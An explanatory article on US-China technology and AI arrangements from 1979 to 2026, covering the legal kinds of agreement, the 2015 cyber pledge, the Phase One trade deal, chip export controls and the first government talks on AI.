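# US-China dialogues and agreements on AI and technology rules

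## What counts as an agreement between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have no treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). They do have statements by their leaders, talks between officials, and a trade truce that suspends some restrictions on technology. In September 2026, they also announced a plan for a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Their oldest agreement on technology is a science pact from 1979.

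News reports use the words "agreement" and "deal" for texts that both governments signed and also for announcements that only one made. To judge whether a government kept a promise, a reader first has to know what kind of promise it was and where to find its wording.

### Kinds of instrument, from strongest to weakest

In international law, a treaty is any written agreement between states that international law governs. States that join one have a duty to observe its terms and are responsible for violations, with remedies such as reparations (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, 2023). American law uses the word more narrowly, for an agreement that the Senate approves by a two-thirds vote and the president then ratifies. Such treaties make up less than 7 per cent of American international agreements since the Second World War era, according to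 the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the Obama administration had not made its nuclear deal with Iran a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore." A treaty binds the country, so it stays in force after the president who ratified it leaves office, though American lawyers still disagree about whether a later president may withdraw from one without Congress's approval.

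The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties, and the foreign ministry oversees the work. Under rules the State Council (2022) announced, officials should report any treaty on vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding it. The National People's Congress' *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) applies to treaties, agreements and other instruments of the same nature. It probably doesn't cover a press announcement after a summit.

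An executive agreement binds both countries under international law just as a treaty does, and it normally has a signed text, but the president concludes it without a Senate vote. The authority may come from an act of Congress, an earlier treaty, or the president's own constitutional powers. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, says it is generally accepted that a president who can make such an agreement alone can also end it alone. A new administration therefore inherits the obligation but, in those cases, can cancel it.

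Trade fits this form badly because the Constitution gives Congress the power over tariffs and foreign commerce. It is doubtful that a president can make a binding trade agreement on presidential authority alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). The last law authorising presidents to negotiate tariff deals for Congress to approve expired in 2021. Presidents can still make non-binding trade commitments without a vote in Congress, and have done so. In an earlier round of trade talks, Chinese negotiators reportedly disliked the idea of a foreign country dictating Chinese law and offered to carry out the deal through regulations and administrative action, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute.

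A joint statement is a single text that both governments issue after a meeting to record what they agreed or intend to do. It creates no legal duty but can still matter a great deal. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the two countries pledged to conduct relations on principles such as respect for sovereignty and non-interference, which opened the way to diplomatic relations in 1979. Joint statements on trade have been scarcer. In May 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) described a text from talks in Geneva as the first "in many years with China". Either government can drop a joint statement without breaking international law, but it then has to explain why it departed from wording it published under its own name.

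Some non-binding texts look like contracts, with numbered articles and a start date. Many are titled "memorandum of understanding", but that title doesn't determine whether a text is binding. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns that the United States has signed memoranda it considers binding. The department's lawyers advise negotiators who want a non-binding text to write "should" or "intend to" instead of "shall" and "agree". Even close allies have disagreed about whether a memorandum is binding. In the 1990s the United States considered certain defence memoranda binding, while Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom regarded them as political commitments. The American and Chinese militaries plan a memorandum on crisis communication, so the same question may come up there.

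Matching readouts are weaker still. A readout is one government's published summary of a meeting, which the other side has not signed. A fact sheet is a list of outcomes that one government publishes afterwards, usually without an agreed text. Where two such documents overlap, each government has at least publicly committed itself to something similar. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their 2015 understanding on cybersecurity this way, through a White House fact sheet and a Chinese readout. Eight years later, Bradley and colleagues noted that the underlying agreement was still undisclosed.

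Washington and Beijing published separate texts of their September 2026 AI announcements. The American text appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text appears in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which Xinhua, the state news agency, published a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, printed the relevant sentences side by side, and they are nearly identical. Both governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, but the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that the two sides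 had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses only "AI".

Both versions use "agree". NOAA's *Guidance on Legal Determinations Under the Case-Zablocki Act*, written for staff of the US ocean and weather agency, lists the word as a possible sign of binding intent, but it is weak evidence in a press release. State Department lawyers look at the mutual intention of the two sides, not just a document's form or title.

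Commitments of this kind can lapse when the government changes, even if no one cancels them. The Biden administration held the first official AI talks with China in May 2024. In April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, Camp and Bachman (2025) wrote in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the administration had not yet indicated whether it would continue the talks. So far the problem has been on the American side, because Xi has led China since 2012.

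A claim by one side does not bind the other, which sometimes describes the matter differently. After meeting Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Trump announced that China had agreed to keep rare earths flowing "openly and freely". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) went further and listed a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed export controls on them. Fortune (2025) reported that China was suggesting the deal was not done. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (May 2026), an expert forum on a Stanford University website, the sociologist Junmin Wang described the Chinese measure as a suspension until November 2026, which is a much weaker commitment than eliminating the controls.

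Fact sheets also leave things out, so a subject's absence from one is poor evidence that the leaders did not discuss it. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals* notes that the American list from the May 2026 Beijing summit did not mention Taiwan, although the subject reportedly featured prominently in the private talks.

### Why governments choose the weaker forms

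Presidents can make a non-binding arrangement on almost any subject, quickly and without Congress. Bradley and colleagues found that negotiators value this flexibility, including how much easier it is to withdraw. They also argue that such arrangements often work much as binding ones do, because international law relies heavily on reciprocity and reputation. A government that breaks its word can expect the other to do the same. This works only if each side can notice a breach, which is easier with a tariff than with work inside an AI laboratory.

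Non-binding instruments used to escape scrutiny in the United States as well. Since a 2022 amendment to the Case-Zablocki Act, the State Department has had to send Congress the texts of significant ones every month and publish many of them. But the law exempts those made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so a memorandum between the US and Chinese militaries might never reach Congress by this route. The law also does not clearly require officials to write down an oral non-binding understanding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), so if two leaders settle something in conversation, there may be no text to send.

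### Official, semi-official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Official talks, or Track 1, take place between governments and are the only talks in which anyone can commit a government. Semi-official talks, or Track 1.5, mix officials with private experts. The officials usually attend in a personal capacity and can suggest ideas without being held to them later. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, involve only private experts, such as academics, retired officials and company researchers.

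Experts in the unofficial talks can agree on a text and publish it, but the text binds no government. The talks are useful as preparation, because participants can work out definitions, learn what the other side fears, and take proposals home to officials. Camp and Bachman want more scientists and engineers in both the semi-official and the unofficial talks, to identify technical problems and solutions. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and recommend a role for its Cooperative Monitoring Center, so they have some stake in the advice.

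### The main bodies on each side

In the United States:

- The White House publishes the readouts and fact sheets. Its National Security Council brings the departments to a common position before a summit.
- The Treasury has led much of the economic negotiation with China. Secretary Scott Bessent also worked on the incident channel in the meetings before the September 2026 summit, as Berkowitz reported.
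- The State Department conducts ordinary diplomacy, and its lawyers decide whether a text counts as binding.
- The Commerce Department contains the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models by voluntary agreement with their makers.

In China:

- The foreign ministry handles diplomacy and publishes readouts of leaders' meetings.
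- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs China's export controls and takes part in the trade talks.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, steers industrial policy and large investments, including computing infrastructure.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and the AI services that companies offer to the public.

MOFCOM administers the restrictions it negotiates over, while Bessent's Treasury Department negotiates over restrictions that BIS, part of the Commerce Department, has to write and enforce. The Communist Party leadership ranks above all the Chinese ministries and makes the final decision on anything important.

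### Chips, export controls and rare earths

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Developers build one by training a network of many billions of adjustable numbers. They feed it enormous amounts of text and other data, measure how wrong its predictions are, and have computers correct the numbers slightly, over and over. Each correction is simple arithmetic, but training requires so much of it that an ordinary computer could not finish in a practical amount of time.

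Developers train AI models on specialised chips that perform many calculations at once and exchange data at high speed. A large training run uses thousands of these chips for weeks or months. A company with older chips can still train models, but it needs more chips, electricity and time to do the same work. It also needs chips to run the finished model for its users.

The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them, using machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms. No country controls the whole supply chain, but American designs, software and tools are used at so many points that the US government can restrict a large part of the trade.

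US export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to certain countries or users. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can set a performance limit above which chips need a licence to go to China. It can also put a foreign organisation on its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to send that organisation controlled American technology. Officials may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Some of the rules also cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

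China's strongest source of leverage is rare earths, a group of 17 metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. Manufacturers need them for the small, powerful magnets in electric motors, aircraft, missiles and computer drives. The ores are not especially scarce, but separating the metals from one another is dirty and technically demanding. Over several decades, China built up most of the world's separation capacity and magnet production. MOFCOM can require a licence for these exports, much as BIS can for chips.

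US limits on chip exports slow Chinese AI companies over months and years, while Chinese limits on magnet exports can stop an American assembly line within weeks. Both become less effective with use, because each gives the other country a reason to build its own supply. Chinese officials have held back purchases of Nvidia chips that the US government had approved, partly from fear of depending on them.

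People in Washington disagree over whether to use this leverage more or less. Some want to press harder because they assume the United States can soon end its dependence on Chinese rare earths. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute rejected that assumption in the DigiChina forum and warned of a cycle "in which every control invites retaliation". According to Triolo, the core of the October 2025 truce was each side's pledge to avoid steps the other would view as a major escalation, above all in chips and rare earths. Under such a pledge, each government has to judge what the other would consider major.

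### Arrangements from 1979 to 2026

| Date | Arrangement | Kind of instrument |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Science and technology agreement | Signed executive agreement |
| September 2015 | Understanding on cybersecurity | Matching fact sheet and readout |
| January 2020 | "Phase One" trade agreement, with chapters on intellectual property and technology transfer | Signed executive agreement |
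| November 2023 | Decision to hold government talks on AI | Matching readouts |
| May 2024 | First government talks on AI, in Geneva | Official talks, separate readouts |
| November 2024 | Statement on AI and nuclear weapons | Matching readouts |
| December 2024 | Protocol to the 1979 science agreement | Signed amendment to an executive agreement |
| May 2025 | Tariff reductions, in Geneva | Joint statement |
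| October–November 2025 | Trade truce | Separate announcements |
| May 2026 | Outcomes of the Beijing summit | Separate announcements |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Matching fact sheet and list of outcomes |

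## Earlier technology agreements and how they were kept, 1979 to 2024

Before the two governments began discussing AI, they made several technology agreements that are now old enough to judge by their results. The main ones are a 1979 science agreement, a 2015 pledge not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and a January 2020 trade deal. Most of the evidence on how far China kept them comes from American officials and companies, and Chinese officials dispute much of it.

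### The science agreement of 1979

President Jimmy Carter and Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Agreement in January 1979, the month their countries established diplomatic relations. Both governments wanted to counter the Soviet Union, and China was then far behind Western countries in science, according to an Associated Press report that LatestLY carried. VOA reports that the agreement was meant to support agriculture, energy, space, health, the environment, earth sciences, engineering and scholarly exchange.

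The 1979 US-China science and technology agreement sets general terms under which agencies and scientists in the two countries arrange their own projects. It therefore contains few promises that either side could clearly break, and the best sign of its value to the two governments is that they kept renewing it, usually every five years. The last full renewal came under the first Trump administration, according to the South China Morning Post.

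By 2023, renewing the agreement had become difficult in Washington. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement*, both supporters and critics said that the text did not reflect the American shift towards treating China as a strategic competitor. Some also said that it did not account for China's growing technological strength or the risks of doing joint research there. The two governments extended the agreement twice, by six months each time, to allow time for negotiation, but they had not finished when the second extension expired, and the agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024.

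On 13 December 2024, officials signed a protocol in Beijing that amended the agreement and extended it for five years. They backdated the extension to the day the agreement lapsed, so formally there was no gap. The amended agreement is much narrower. It covers only basic research and excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies, according to McKenzie (2024) in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*. The State Department counts artificial intelligence and quantum computing among these technologies, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* and other versions of the same Associated Press story. A State Department official gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what the agreement still covers, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported.

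The protocol also has stronger terms on researcher safety, settling disputes and "data reciprocity", meaning that each side should get comparable access to the other's data. These additions suggest what American officials thought had gone wrong under the old text. Several US government agencies now have to review current and proposed projects together.

The Chinese account differs mostly in emphasis. Lan (2024), in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, a report in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, presented the signing as a long-awaited renewal but also reported that the protocol had narrowed the scope of cooperation. Both governments signed the same text, which became public in April 2025 (CSIS, *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*), so readers can check both accounts against it.

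The oldest technology agreement between the two countries thus gives them no basis for developing AI together. It is less clear whether the agreement would permit joint research on AI safety. The State Department said the agreement "does not facilitate the development" of such technologies, and safety testing is arguably not development. An American agency would still have to get such a project through the new review.

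### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

The second agreement followed two and a half years of American pressure, described in *Redline Drawn* (2016) by FireEye, an American network security company. In February 2013 FireEye's Mandiant unit attributed years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks, and by late August American newspapers were reporting that the administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. About a week before Xi's state visit in September, Obama told business leaders that the coming measures would show China that the United States was more than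 "mildly upset".

Chinese officials denied the accusations throughout. A foreign ministry spokesman called Mandiant's report irresponsible and unprofessional. After Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked documents on American surveillance in 2013, the state-run Global Times accused the United States of hypocrisy.

On 25 September 2015, the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors." The English wording comes from the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015). Each part of it limits the promise:

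- It covers governments, and private hackers only where a government knowingly supports them.
- It covers theft, so merely breaking into a network does not clearly violate it.
- It covers theft meant to help companies compete. Spying on a foreign ministry or a weapons programme remains outside it, and so does taking a company's files for military use.

The last limit mattered to both sides. American intelligence agencies also break into foreign networks, and the Obama administration wanted to separate that work from stealing designs to give to a competitor. Because the pledge applied equally to both governments, Xi could make it without admitting that China had done anything wrong. "Confrontation and friction are not the right choice for both sides," Xi said at a White House news conference, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). Obama said at the same news conference that the question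 was whether action would follow. American officials told reporters that the Chinese government had begun taking the matter more seriously, whatever it said in public.

The presidents also promised that their governments would answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases, within their own laws, and report back on the results. They created a ministerial dialogue to review how quickly and how well each side answered. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security would lead the American side. China would send an official of ministerial rank, along with representatives of its ministries of public security, state security and justice and its internet regulator. The group would meet by the end of 2015 and then twice a year.

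The hotline was part of this dialogue. Officials could use it to escalate a request for help that ran into trouble. It was meant for following up on police work, a much narrower purpose than warning of an emergency, which is what the incident channel announced in September 2026 is for. The fact sheet set no deadline for answering a call and no consequence for ignoring one. The dialogue at first met on schedule, in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. The Trump administration replaced it in 2017 with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity.

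### Did the hacking stop?

FireEye published the best-known evidence nine months after the pledge. Its analysts studied 72 groups that they suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. They found that these groups had broken into 262 networks from outside between early 2013 and May 2016, including 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

The analysts recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the drop at 90 per cent in two years and cited security executives and government advisers who thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

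The count is an imperfect test of the pledge. FireEye could see only the networks of its customers and of companies that hired it after a breach. Hackers who had become better at hiding would look the same in its data as hackers who had stopped. The analysts also counted every kind of intrusion, although the pledge covers only theft for commercial advantage. They acknowledged that they often could not tell commercial theft from other intrusions. Navigation software, for example, is useful to both an air force and a manufacturer, and an outsider rarely learns who ends up using the stolen files. However, FireEye sold protection against hackers, so it had little commercial reason to report a decline.

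After the pledge, FireEye saw 13 groups continue to break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One collected data on navigation software from an American technology company and apparently prepared to send it out. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye did not see them take anything. These intrusions do not prove that the Chinese government broke its promise, because the analysts could not establish how much the state directed each group. Some may have been contractors, patriotic volunteers or ordinary criminals.

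The main reason to doubt that the pledge reduced intrusions is that they began to decline in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi announced it. Intrusions fell further before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. Its analysts concluded that the agreement was "one point amongst dramatic changes" and suggested other causes for the decline.

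One possible explanation for the fall in hacking is that Xi reorganised the military, bringing hacking units under tighter central control, and campaigned against officials who used state resources for private gain. Officers who had been selling stolen designs on the side would have had good reason to stop, so hacking could have fallen without any American pressure. But the largest step in the reorganisation, the creation of a Strategic Support Force that took over cyber operations, came only on 31 December 2015, after most of the fall had happened.

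Kevin Mandia, who had founded Mandiant and had just become FireEye's chief executive, pointed to American actions instead. In an interview that NDTV published, he cited the embarrassment of the 2013 report and the indictment of the five officers. The dates fit this explanation better, since the indictments came in May 2014, just before the decline began. But the timing is not conclusive, because Xi had also taken charge of a new central body for internet security that February.

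A third possibility is that Chinese hackers changed their methods. The security company CrowdStrike later described how hackers had gone from taking whatever they could find to making fewer, more targeted intrusions. This change would look like restraint in a count of intrusions, even if hackers were still stealing the most valuable secrets. CrowdStrike's *An End to “Smash-and-Grab” and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* also reported that Chinese activity against Western targets was rising again.

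By 2018 the US government had concluded that the pledge was failing. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements for the president, had begun an investigation in August 2017 under Section 301 of the Trade Act, a law that allows the United States to penalise unfair foreign trade practices. In March 2018 it found, among other things, that China had conducted and supported break-ins at American companies to obtain their trade secrets. An update that November went further, describing a state-backed campaign that was growing more intense and sophisticated. IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft* noted that the update appeared shortly before a summit and that officials who favoured a hard line seemed to be strengthening their case.

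In December 2018 the Justice Department also charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from more than 45 American technology companies in association with the Ministry of State Security, one of the Chinese bodies assigned to the 2015 dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry denied the accusation, and no court has tested it because the two men never came to trial.

Chinese hacking of American companies probably fell sharply for two or three years, more because of indictments and the threat of sanctions than because of the text of the pledge. Some of the hacking probably returned later in a form that was harder to detect.

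### The Phase One trade deal of 2020

In July 2018 the United States responded to the Section 301 findings with a 25 per cent duty on Chinese goods worth about $34 billion a year. China retaliated, and by September 2019 American duties covered most of what the United States bought from China. The "Phase One" agreement, signed on 15 January 2020, paused this escalation. The United States cut one set of duties from 15 to 7.5 per cent, indefinitely suspended another that had been about to begin, and kept most of the rest.

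The US-China Phase One agreement is 96 pages long and has seven chapters. Two deal with intellectual property and technology transfer, and the others cover farm products, financial services, exchange rates, additional purchases and disputes. *US-China Phase One Deal* (Zhou and Gao, 2020) summarised the chapters a week after the signing.

The technology chapter of the Phase One agreement addresses an old complaint from foreign companies that Chinese officials let them into the market only if they shared their technology with a Chinese partner. The chapter bans this, and also bans the state from directing Chinese investors to buy foreign companies for their technology in sectors that its industrial plans favour. USTR's *Phase One Agreement Technology Transfer Fact Sheet* called these commitments novel and binding. The Chinese government has always denied that it forced anyone to hand over technology.

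Each government enforces the agreement by complaining to the other. No neutral judge takes part, so in practice each country judges its own case. A government that believes the other has broken a promise first appeals to an office the other has set up for such complaints. If the officials there cannot resolve the matter, it goes up in stages to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier. If they also fail, the complaining government may suspend a commitment of its own or take some other proportionate measure, such as a tariff. The other government may not retaliate if it thinks the complaint was made in good faith. If it thinks otherwise, its remedy is to leave the agreement. The American Action Forum, a Washington research group, doubted from the start that the United States could enforce the technology provisions well.

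The purchase commitments were far easier to check. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at the 2017 rate. A study by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, reported by Fortune (2021), found that China's first-year purchases of the goods in the deal fell more than 40 per cent short of the target. The institute held the pandemic, which had disrupted trade everywhere, only partly responsible.

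China did not make up the shortfall in the second year. According to USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), the commitments for the two years came to more than $535 billion, and purchases fell short by more than $217 billion. China therefore bought about $318 billion worth, less than the roughly $335 billion that the target would have been without the extra $200 billion. By the US government's figures, China bought none of the additional goods and services it had promised.

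American assessments of China's conduct on technology have varied. USTR found in a May 2024 review that the tariffs had encouraged China to take steps towards ending some of the practices in question. One visible change was a foreign investment law, in force since January 2020, that prohibits Chinese officials from forcing technology transfer by administrative means. In October 2025, USTR said that China appeared to have broken its commitments on intellectual property and forced technology transfer. It gave a figure for the shortfall in purchases but no examples of broken technology commitments, and asked companies to supply some.

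That request shows the practical difficulty. A new law is public, but if a local official hints that a company would get a permit faster by sharing its designs, the hint leaves little trace, and the company may keep quiet for fear of losing its business in China.

By contrast, the Chinese State Council's information office said in an April 2025 white paper that China had honoured Phase One and that the United States had violated it, citing American export controls and sanctions on Chinese companies. This complaint has some merit. The economist Chad Bown, writing about the same period, counted export controls among the American measures likely to affect trade between the two countries. The target for sales to China was harder to reach while the United States forbade the sale of some of its most valuable products there. But export controls alone cannot explain the shortfall, which affected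 almost every category of purchase.

The United States did not act on Phase One until October 2025, when it opened another Section 301 investigation. The law firm Baker Botts (2025) noted that the announcement did not mention the agreement's own dispute chapter. American officials held a public hearing that December, almost four years after the purchasing period had ended. By then the two governments had agreed to the 2025 trade truce, which dealt with newer tariffs and restrictions.

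### Why some promises changed behaviour

Three agreements are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest some things to look for in a promise about technology.

Precise wording helped because it let outsiders check whether an agreement was being kept. FireEye could measure whether intrusions had fallen, and trade officials could compare promised figures with actual ones. Nobody could test the general terms of the 1979 agreement this way. The 2015 pledge was precise about conduct but also depended on intent, which was almost impossible to check. A promise not to use AI for a forbidden purpose would be similarly hard to check, since the same model can serve many purposes.

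Penalties mattered most when they were imminent and credible. In September 2015, American officials had already drafted sanctions against China, and Xi was about to arrive in Washington. Under Phase One, most American tariffs stayed in place after the signing, so China had less to gain by complying, and the United States took years to respond when China bought less than it had agreed to. The science agreement had no penalty except expiry, but the expiry date gave American negotiators a reason to reopen the text and leverage to get better terms.

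The other side's ability to observe the conduct also mattered, but it was not enough in Phase One. Trade statistics made China's purchases more visible than any hacking operation, yet China still missed the target, partly because its government only partly controlled the purchases. It could direct state companies to buy soybeans or gas, but it could not make travellers fly or factories order parts during a pandemic. Giving an order to a military hacking unit is much easier, and private security companies could see at least some of the results.

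## Chip controls and the first AI talks, 2022 to May 2024

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and it planned to refuse most applications. Unlike the science agreement, the hacking pledge and Phase One, these controls did not rely on China to keep a promise. The Chinese delegation objected to them at the two governments' first talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024.

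### What the two chip rules restricted

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022 and brought it into force in stages over two weeks. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the new licence requirements covered:

- powerful AI chips going to China, and computers containing them
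- goods for use in Chinese supercomputers
- some chip-making machines, and other goods going to Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory
- work by American citizens and companies that helps those factories
- a wider range of foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

The rule therefore limited what China could make as well as what it could buy. Officials were to review most chip license applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to. They applied the same presumption to applications to supply Chinese-owned factories, but judged those for foreign-owned factories in China case by case, since companies from allied countries also made chips there.

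BIS's 2022 rule defined a "powerful" chip by two tests, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both. The first was for calculating speed. The number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. The second test was whether the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and the A100's speed was exactly 600.

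By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a new version of the A100. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. The slower links made it somewhat worse for large training runs, but Chinese companies could still buy most of the performance the rule was meant to block.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test and requiring a licence for any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. It also added a test of "performance density", which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of 1,600 or more needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. For example, a chip of 250 square millimetres with a score of 1,600 has a density of 6.4, and three of them would match one chip at the 4,800 limit. The density test was meant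 to prevent companies from combining small chips in this way, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also required exporters to get a licence to send the chips to a longer list of countries. Officials would normally approve these sales, but not if the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explained that otherwise a Chinese company could have built a data centre abroad and trained its models there. BIS was more lenient with some chips just below the limits and with powerful chips not designed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers. Exporters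 could sell some of these after notifying BIS.

### The stated aim and China's objection

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military and human rights reasons for the controls. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), said that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. BIS also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military industry, made it harder to tell which goods would end up in weapons. A control that applied only to known military buyers would therefore miss many of the cases BIS cared about.

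Chinese officials said the chip controls were really meant to hold back China's economy. Xi told Biden in November 2023 that stifling China's technological progress was "nothing but a move to contain China's high-quality development", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). American officials repeatedly denied this. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a small number of technologies.

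Both sides can find support in the American texts. The rules focus on the most advanced chips and leave most trade alone. But they apply to every buyer in China, including hospitals and online shops, because the same chip can train a model for any of them. In the 2023 rule, BIS also cited the law behind its powers, which treats American leadership in science and manufacturing as a requirement of national security. If security includes keeping a lead, it is hard to separate a security measure from one meant to slow a competitor.

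Companies also complained about the speed of the first rule. One told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and others asked for more warning. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile machines and parts. By the same reasoning, American officials could never give the Chinese government useful notice of a new control, even if they set up a channel to discuss existing ones.

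### Gallium, germanium and the exchange on enforcement

China responded with its own export controls. On 3 July 2023, MOFCOM and the customs administration announced that exporters would need a licence for gallium and germanium from 1 August. China is the main producer of both minor metals. Manufacturers use gallium in radar, radio chips and LEDs, and germanium in fibre-optic cable and infrared lenses. The controls covered eight gallium items and six germanium items, and exporters had to report their foreign buyers and the metals' intended use, according to The China Project's *China to limit the export of two critical metals used in chips*.

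The notice gave "national security and interests" as the reason, and a foreign ministry spokesperson called China's export controls fair and non-discriminatory. Most outside observers saw the measure as retaliation. Winston & Strawn's *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) described it as a probable response to the chip controls of the United States and its allies. According to LexBlog, a former Chinese vice minister of commerce told the state newspaper China Daily that it was "just the beginning of China's countermeasures". The choice of metals was fairly mild, since AI chips are made mainly from silicon, but the measure showed that China could also license exports on security grounds.

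Malay Mail (2023) reported that Raimondo raised the two metals when she met Commerce Minister Wang Wentao in Beijing on 28 August. The ministers agreed to set up a channel on export controls, and officials held its first meeting the next day. This was some progress, because China had broken off talks on military and other matters a year earlier, after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited Taiwan.

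The two governments described the channel differently. The Commerce Department's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister of Commerce* calls it an "export control enforcement information exchange" meant to reduce misunderstanding of American national security policies. Xinhua's *Chinese commerce minister holds talks with U.S. counterpart* (2023) leaves out the word "enforcement" and calls it a mechanism for both sides to explain their export control systems. Under the American description, US officials would tell China how they apply existing rules, while the Chinese description leaves more room to discuss the rules themselves, including China's own.

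"We are not compromising or negotiating in matters of national security," Raimondo told reporters, according to *U.S., China agree to talk export controls* (McDonald, 2023). She said the aim was transparency. Wang complained to her about American chip policy and said the United States was stretching the idea of national security too far.

Some Republicans thought that even this gave China too much. A letter about her trip, published on the website of the Office of Senator Hagerty (2023), warned that China had for years "dangled working groups" as if they were a concession, while keeping American inspectors out of its factories. But Chinese authorities had apparently been letting some inspections go ahead. In the week before the trip, BIS removed 27 Chinese companies from its Unverified List, which covers companies whose use of American goods officials have been unable to check. Companies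 normally come off the list once officials have checked them. Analysts at Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought the removal might also have smoothed the way for the visit.

The exchange did not lead the United States to soften its rules. BIS issued the stricter chip rule less than two months after the first meeting. When Raimondo met Wang again in November, she repeated that protecting national security was "not negotiable", according to the Commerce Department's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Meeting with Minister of Commerce of China*.

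### From Woodside to Geneva

After her trip to Beijing, Raimondo also described "good discussions" on possible cooperation on AI "guardrails and safety" (ICAS, 2023). Biden and Xi discussed the subject on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco. The new chip rule took effect two days later.

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which reports that the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through government talks. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote only that they had agreed to promote dialogue and cooperation in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI". It did not mention risk or safety in connection with the talks, and elsewhere it listed AI beside climate change as a field for cooperation. The two governments had not published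 a shared purpose for the talks.

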